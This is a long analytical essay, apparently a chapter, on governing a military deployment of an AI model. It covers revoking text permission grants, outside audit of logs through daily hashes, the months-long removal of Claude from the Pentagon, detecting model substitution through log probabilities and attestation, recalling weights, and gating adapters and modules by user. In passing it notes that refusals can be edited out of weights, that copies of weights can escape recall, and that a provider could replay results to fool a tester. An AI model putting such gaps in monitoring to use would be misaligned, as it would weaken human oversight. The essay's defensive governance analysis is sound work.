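Neither court had to decide who should be able to withdraw a permission. The Pentagon's concern has a fairly simple technical solution: the agency runs the model on its own servers and uses its own software to add the grants. The security officer could then end WD-3 in minutes, and no company could end it. Claude Gov was already close to this arrangement because the department and its contractors controlled the deployed model. The dispute was about what the contract allowed.

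The agency would still depend on how the supplier had trained the model to treat text grants. But the unit can test this behavior before relying on the model, and the supplier cannot reverse it during an operation. The agency can get the same independence by running changed weights on its own servers, provided it keeps the original weights w for a rollback.

Agency control creates the opposite problem, because an agency that alone holds the grants and the logs is auditing itself. Suppose the head of the weapons-document team extends the six grants to August without approval and adds ten more accounts. The software applies the new list, and the log on the unit's own server records it accurately. If only she and her staff read the log, nobody will object. The harm might be small with captured rocket drawings, but with a ban on surveillance of Americans, only the people under the ban could check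 whether they had followed it.

OpenAI's answer to this problem is to have the supplier do the monitoring, but the supplier then also controls the filters. To separate monitoring from control, an outside body, such as an inspector general's office with cleared staff, could receive a continuous copy of the grant list and the log without being able to change or stop the model. The agency would keep that power, and the outside body would know each time an official used it.

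The unit could also make later edits to its log detectable without showing the log to anyone. At the end of each day, it could send the SHA-256 hash of that day's log to the outside body, or even to Anthropic. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the 90 days would produce 2,880 bytes with no readable content. If someone edited the 14 April entries in June, that day's log would no longer match its hash. The hashes would not reveal an event that the software never logged, or an entry that was false from the start.

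If the model's weights were modified, these records would also have to include the hash of the checkpoint on each server. Otherwise, the outside body could see that A17 sent a request but not whether w or w′ processed it.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Withdrawing a supplier from a department takes much longer than revoking a context grant, which only requires leaving a paragraph out of the model's context. The removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how long a withdrawal takes.

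Several civilian agencies cut off access to Anthropic's models almost immediately. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on 27 February, and the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access on 3 March, and the Treasury had lost access by the end of that week. Where staff reached Claude through a shared service or a subscription, blocking it was much like removing accounts from a list.

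The Pentagon needed far longer:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth orders an end to Claude's use within six months | 0 |
| 5 March | Chief information officer gives units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 6 |
| 27 August | Six-month period ends | 181 |
| 1 September | 180-day period ends | 186 |
| 10 September | Michael tells reporters that about 90% "has transitioned" | 195 |
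| Early October | Department announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | About 220 |

These dates come from officials, and the 90% is Michael's spoken estimate. He did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or requests.

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, was a large part of the difficulty of removing Claude. Palantir operates the system. Analysts used it to gather satellite images and drone footage, and passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks that included identifying possible targets, according to BBC reporting carried by La Nación. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that removing Claude quickly would have been hard because it was built into Maven, and that such systems are not simply plug and play. A former senior defence official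 also described concern inside the department about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers.

Instructions tuned for one model may work badly with its replacement, and engineers must check every tool that requires replies in a certain form. The new model also needs permission to run on the network, which Courtney estimates takes three to six months or longer for military software generally. The department had only one model in these systems, so it could not route requests to another that officials had already approved.

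Accounts conflict on when Claude left Maven. According to Vincent, Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude until about the end of September, including through Maven and in operations against Iran. Michael may have meant the main production system, while other teams still had access. His claim is specific but unverified, the BBC had several sources but most are anonymous, and nobody outside the department could settle the matter.

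The delay supports the Pentagon's first premise, since a department that takes seven months to replace a supplier depends on it. It also weakens the claim that Claude was too dangerous to keep, because the military continued to use it for most of that time.

Some of Claude's work, such as software, may also remain after the model is removed. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the designation under § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system.

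### Checking which model is running

To settle the disagreement about Maven, an outsider would need to find out which model was answering. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes a cheap test for a related question, whether the model behind a service has changed since an earlier date.

Some services will return, as logarithms, the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these numbers. They vary slightly between identical requests, because the server processes other users' requests at the same time and may use different chips. So the tester collects ten samples on each occasion and calculates the average value for each token, a on the first occasion and b on the second. With n different tokens in the samples, the distance between the two occasions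 is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, summed over all n tokens.

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the tester pools all 20 samples, then repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups of ten and recalculates S. If very few shuffles give an S as large as the original, the tester can conclude that something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 variants of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made the variants by further training, adding adapters or random noise, and deleting weights. The overall score was 0.915, meaning that a changed model had a larger S than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing whole replies 0.670. The test often detected a single step of ordinary further training. At one check an hour, the test would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared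 with $332 for the algebra questions.

Adapters were harder to detect. In one small model, a training step with an adapter changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full training. An adapter trained on the unit's 4,000 documents would take far more than one step and would probably be easier to find, though the experiments stopped at 512 steps.

The method should also respond to a change in the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues list this among the changes they want to detect, though none of their variants included one. If it does respond, the unit could use it on 30 May to look for leftovers of WD-3. An inspector would send "x" from account A17 and from an account that never had the grant, and compare the numbers. This might catch a forgotten note that 300 borderline requests would miss. But the test cannot show whether a difference comes from a paragraph, an adapter or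 a different type of chip.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody has confirmed what happened. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the numbers the method needs. A provider could also learn to recognise the letter "x" and replay saved results, so a careful tester would vary the prompt. The 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues compared worked almost equally well.

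On a classified network, the main obstacle to checking a model is access. Anthropic could not send even a one-letter prompt to Claude Gov. An inspector with a clearance and an account could, but she would also need a baseline for comparison, which she could record from the approved checkpoint on the same servers.

Cryptographic proofs that a reply came from a particular model would give stronger evidence. Chauvin and colleagues report that one method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is too slow for ordinary use. A faster method exists, but it still needs whoever runs the server to cooperate.

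Hardware attestation also requires cooperation. Some processors can produce a signed report on the software they have loaded. A check of the unit's server might go like this:

1. The inspector sends the server a random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the loaded software, in a set-up that also covers the weights.
3. It signs the hash together with the random number, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
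4. The inspector verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the one in the approval.

The random number prevents the unit from reusing an old report. Someone with a clearance could carry the number into an isolated network and bring out the report, which need not contain classified text. The inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and she learns only about the server she checked. Attestation distinguishes w from w′ exactly. A text grant leaves the weights unchanged, so the report would have to cover the software that adds the permission paragraphs, and she would still need the list of accounts that the software was using.

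### Getting weights back

An inspector who finds no copy of Claude on one server cannot rule out copies on others. A Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but that statement likewise does not rule out copies held by contractors or on backup systems.

Weights are ordinary files that can be copied without leaving a mark on the original. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A hash can confirm that a particular copy is present, but no calculation can rule out others elsewhere. When a supplier recalls its weights, it can ask for an inventory, a log of every transfer and signed certificates of destruction, or send someone to watch the drives being wiped. These measures help only with copies that are on record.

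Encryption could make recall more reliable. The supplier could deliver the weights encrypted, with a key that processors receive only after attestation and must renew every week. Once renewals stopped, every encrypted copy would become unusable, including forgotten backups. Anyone who had already extracted the decrypted weights would still have them.

But whoever controls the renewals can also stop the model during an operation. If the supplier held the key, it would have the kill switch that the Pentagon wrongly believed Anthropic had. If the agency held it, the supplier would again have only the agency's promise. A third party could hold a spare key so that neither side could stop the model alone, but then the supplier could not enforce a recall by itself. Any supplier that can recall a model without the customer's consent can also switch it off while the customer is using it.

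A leftover copy of a model poses more risk if its refusals have already been removed. Anyone who finds w′ has the analysts' full latitude on any suitable computer, with no account, expiry date or log. An old copy of WD-3 is only two lines of text, which do little without a model that accepts them through the right channel. A skilled person could also edit the refusals out of a copy of w, as FitzGerald and colleagues did with EdgeRunner's model, but would have to do that work first.

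## Weight changes that can be detached and access-controlled

A leftover copy of w′ is dangerous because the weapons training and the rest of the model are in one file. Engineers can instead keep the change in a small separate file, called an adapter, leave the approved weights unchanged, and have the server add the adapter only when one of the six analysts sends a request. A weight change could then have a list of users, an end date and an off switch, like a permission grant. This is a serious objection to any sharp contrast between the two, and it is largely right about records, users and end dates, but an adapter is as hard to read and test as any other weight change.

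### Two thin matrices

The most common kind of adapter is a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA. Engineers freeze a matrix W of the approved model and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If the engineers choose a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The sizes are:

| Matrix | Calculation | Numbers to store |
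|---|---|---|
| W | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| B and A together | 2 × 4,096 × 16 | 131,072 |

The adapter is 1/128 the size of the matrix, or about 0.8%. At that ratio, an adapter for a 40-gigabyte model would take up about 310 megabytes.

The server does not have to calculate W′ at all. For an input x, it can calculate

W′x = Wx + B(Ax).

A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the extra computation is also about 0.8%. If the server leaves out the last term, the result is Wx, exactly what the approved model would have produced.

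The product BA can change all 16.8 million numbers in W, but the change must be a sum of 16 simple parts, the same kind auditors extract when they compare two models. Such a change is often enough to teach a model a narrow subject.

### Choosing an adapter for each request

The rule that decides who gets paragraph WD-3 can also control an adapter. With g(u, t) equal to 1 for the six accounts during the 90 days and 0 otherwise, the server calculates

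Wx + g(u, t) · B(Ax).

The thirty-four other analysts share the server and the file W with the six, but the weapons training never enters their calculations.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for organisations whose data is split between groups, such as agencies with several clearance levels. The method trains one adapter on each group's data. When a user signs in, the surrounding software looks up which groups' data she may see, attaches that list to each of her queries, and uses only the matching adapters. Because the software supplies the list, she cannot add to it by typing.

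They also describe a test for auditors. The auditor signs in as a user with access to a set of data and asks a question about it, then asks the same question as a user without access. If the two results are hard to tell apart, the switch is not working. On versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best of their five statistical tests could tell which adapter was active with a score of at least 0.99 on all five datasets (guessing would score 0.5). These results, each from a single training run, show that the switch works, but not what a determined user with legitimate access could get out of the model.

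Commercial products use the same idea. IBM Developer, the company's site for programmers, recommends a single shared model with access policies that determine which adapters a user can activate. *AC-LoRA*, a system for company chatbots, selects adapters by both the user's permissions and how closely the question resembles the documents each adapter was trained on. For the unit, this could keep the weapons adapter off when one of the six asks about leave forms, though a similarity score is a less definite boundary than a tag on a document.

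The access record needs only small changes. The entry for account A17 would list the adapter and its hash in place of the wording of WD-3, along with the hash of the adapter's base model. Engineers would record how they trained the adapter as they would for any weight change. The audit log should name the adapter used for each request, because the hash of W stays the same whether or not the server adds an adapter to it. An inspector who checked only the base file would find the approved model and could miss the adapter.

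### A key in the request

A different design moves the access decision from the access list into the model itself. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents LOCKET, a system designed to stop models from revealing personal details they learned from private documents. Each organisation gets a secret token, which its software places at the start of a request. A small trained gate reads the token and selects one adapter. With the right token, the model can use the private details, and with a wrong or missing token it gets an adapter that masks them.

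In tests on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the gate selected the right adapter every time. The selection depends only on the first token, so nothing a user types after it can change which adapter is selected. If someone steals a key, the organisation replaces it and refits the gate, without retraining the model or the adapters.

For the six analysts, a list in ordinary software seems the better choice. It needs no training, and the unit can end one person's access without changing anyone else's, whereas LOCKET's keys belong to organisations. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also exclude misuse by people with a valid key from their design's scope, which is reasonable because no switch can prevent it.

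Other researchers train the model itself to respond according to the user's role. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle user-dependent signal to each query and train the model to give out sensitive information only when the signal marks an authorised person. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares a model trained to write role-dependent answers with two kinds of separate classifier that decide whether to allow a request. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) uses database questions and formal role rules to compare simple prompting and fine-tuning with a two-step process that separates the access decision from the answer.

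A model trained to judge whether a role permits an answer has the weaknesses of both approaches. Its weights have changed, so the unit has to retest it for all forty analysts, and a correct decision is still only probable. Relying on the prompt alone may be worse. Jayaraman and colleagues told the model in its prompt which data a user could access, and found this ineffective. That result concerns knowledge already trained into shared weights, which a text grant also tries to control.

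### Two adapters at once

An analyst may need two permissions. Within one matrix, the adapters simply add up:

W′x = Wx + B₁(A₁x) + B₂(A₂x).

But a model has many layers, with steps between them that are not simple sums, so the effect on the final answer is not the sum of the two separate effects. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways of serving users who may see two sets of data. They measured how far the model's accuracy on those users' questions fell when the server switched to adapters for unrelated data. A large fall means that the right adapters were contributing a lot. The figures are for the Llama model:

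| Method | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | News stories (RCV1) | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 | 0.03 | None |
| Merge the two into one adapter | 0.18 | 0.04 | A merging step for each combination |
| Train one new adapter on both sets of data | 0.59 | 0.24 | New training for each combination |

Averaging led to what the researchers call catastrophic degradation beyond two sets of data. Training a joint adapter worked much better and held up with five sets, but n sets of data can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. With five permissions, the unit might need 31 adapters, although in practice it would train only the combinations its staff hold. *Permit* (2026) likewise argues that methods that give each area its own adapter are hard to extend to detailed or layered permissions.

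For the analyst who has both WD-3 and the raid-planning permission, a text-grant system adds two paragraphs, and the testers check the combination. With adapters, the unit has to train a third adapter before the testers can check it.

### Tying a capability to a verified user

An adapter adds knowledge or willingness to a model that everyone shares. A more ambitious idea is to train the model so that the shared weights never contain a dangerous capability.

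In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) points out that the same question about viral surface proteins may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone with worse intentions. A safety system that looks only at the wording has to treat them alike. Wybitul proposes verifying users, for example through their institutions, and sorting the model's outputs into risk categories. The system would then answer only if the user's credentials match the category.

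To do the sorting, Wybitul proposes small expert modules inside the model, each with a gate. A request would go through five steps:

1. The model begins to answer.
2. If the answer needs advanced virology, the gate to the virology module opens.
3. A program outside the model detects that the gate has opened.
4. The program checks whether the user may have advanced virology.
5. If she may not, the program stops the answer.

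Gating weight changes by kind of knowledge would limit purpose better than tagging documents. If a captured notebook contains both rocket drawings and informers' addresses, the weapons gate should open for the drawings but stay closed for the addresses. Gating would also record what kind of knowledge an answer required, which an ordinary log does not.

Nobody has shown that the gate works. Wybitul calls this part of the design theoretical and writes that it still needs testing in larger language models. Researchers have tested only gradient routing, the training technique the gate depends on.

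### Gradient routing

During training, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the model's error on the current example. Normally, any example can move any weight. In gradient routing, engineers reserve some weights for one subject and block the updates that examples on that subject would make elsewhere. If θ_s stands for the shared weights and θ_r for the reserved ones, an example about virology produces the update

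(Δθ_s, Δθ_r) = (0, Δθ_r).

Knowledge about virology should collect in θ_r, a subset of the model's weights. Setting θ_r to zero after training removes that knowledge, and keeping θ_r gives a second model that still has it.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights by routing 20 tokens, including "virus" and "genome", to a small part of its first eight layers. After the researchers removed that part and retrained the model on some virology text, its prediction error was 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on general web text.

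Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, about 4% of the text, to a small share of each layer. To find out whether the knowledge had really gone, they retrained the reduced model on biology and counted how much text it needed to catch up with an ordinary model:

| How biology was kept out | Biology text needed to catch up |
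|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The original training contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so anyone trying to restore the subject would need to train on about two-thirds of that amount. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

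The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The shared weights learned about as much Spanish as they would have from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. This leak shrank as the models grew, but the largest model tested there had only 64 million weights.

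The experiments used smaller models than agencies use. A 20B model is about 80 times the size of the Wikipedia model. The researchers measured prediction error but did not test whether either version could help with a real biological task. They also expect that someone could supply the missing knowledge in the context. Captured weapons papers contain such knowledge, so an analyst without the weapons module could still upload a drawing and ask what it shows.

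### Modules that a server can switch

Shilov and colleagues produced two versions of a model from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several modules that a server can turn on and off separately. Each layer calculates

output = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(input), summed over all modules i,

where E₁ is the large core, which is always on, and m is 1 or 0 for each smaller module. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of capabilities from a single training run. Their system, GRAM, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for an organisation's private code.

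They compared GRAM with training a separate model for each set of capabilities, which is the obvious but expensive way to keep a subject out. The most complete figures come from children's stories, where each module held one topic, such as alien encounters. A score of 0.77 means that the model predicted the text as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training:

| Method | General stories | Topic switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, after retraining on them |
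|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came close to the separate models in every column. The scores for missing topics look high because children's stories share most of their language, so even a model not trained on a topic predicts much of it correctly. Roland and colleagues also trained models on more realistic text and found that the gap between missing and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

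In a model with 800 million weights trained on scientific papers, web text and code, ordinary adapters on a filtered base did about as well as GRAM. When several adapters were active, though, their scores fell in every category, which fits what Jayaraman and colleagues found. GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules on. GRAM also did better with poor labels. When half the training text had no label, it scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This advantage is important because, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, filtering requires finding almost every relevant example.

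Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM combines better. They also do not know how later training to follow instructions and refuse requests would affect such a model, though it might blur the boundary between modules. Their tests retrained the model on only about half a million tokens per subject, so they modelled an attacker with limited means.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's parameters by privilege is impractical, because it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability without damaging the model. It proposes steering the model's activations instead. The GRAM results are evidence that parameters can be divided this way for broad subjects such as virology, at least in small models. They do not settle the question for closely related subjects,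 and Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible where subjects overlap heavily. The unit needs to separate explaining why a rocket failed from advising how to fix it, and these overlap so heavily that one module would almost certainly hold both.

### How close an adapter comes to a grant

The inspector can answer several of her questions as well with an adapter as with a text grant. The access list shows the same names, approvals and dates, and if the training lowers the model's quality, as EdgeRunner's edit did, it does so only for the six users.

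Switching off an adapter revokes a permission as cleanly as removing the granting paragraph from the context. Unlike rolling back the weights, it also keeps later improvements to the shared model. Saved notes and open conversations remain a risk, as they do when any grant is revoked.

Reading an adapter is harder. A model with 200 matrices of the size above would have an adapter of about 26 million numbers. Its low rank helps, because an auditor has at most 16 parts per matrix to translate into words. But those words might not show whether the training had strengthened or weakened refusals, a problem Petrowitsch and colleagues had with their own adapters.

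Testing is no easier. The unit needs a full set of trials for the six analysts' work, though not for the thirty-four's. The unit must also retrain the adapter for each new base model, as with any weight change.

An adapter also stops being detachable once somebody merges it. Anyone who holds W and BA can calculate W + BA once and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint. Someone might do this for an innocent reason, such as avoiding the 0.8% of extra work on a server that only the six use. The merged file is w′, in which the weapons training affects every request and can't be switched off. A server that loads only approved files would reject it because its hash differs from the approved model's, but another computer would not.

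The server needs both the base model and the adapter to answer authorized users, so its administrator can always merge them. Someone who steals only the adapter gets much less, unless the base model is public. If the base model is an open one such as gpt-oss-20b, the thief can download it and combine the two.

### The six analysts with an adapter

The unit would keep the approved model on its server and train an adapter on the 4,000 weapons documents. From 1 March, whenever one of the six accounts sent a request that included a captured document, the software would add the adapter and log the adapter's hash. Everyone else would continue to use the approved weights. On 30 May the software would stop adding the adapter, without a rollback or any interruption for the other analysts.

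The work before 1 March is harder than with WD-3. Engineers have to prepare the documents, train the adapter and run the trials. If the model gives advice on improving a rocket during the trials, they have to add examples of the refusals they want, train the adapter further and start the trials again.

The adapter file also still exists on 30 May. The unit may want to keep one copy so that an inspector can reconstruct what the six had. It should store that copy away from the model server so that nobody can add it to a request or merge it by mistake. An old copy of WD-3 can stay on file with the approvals.
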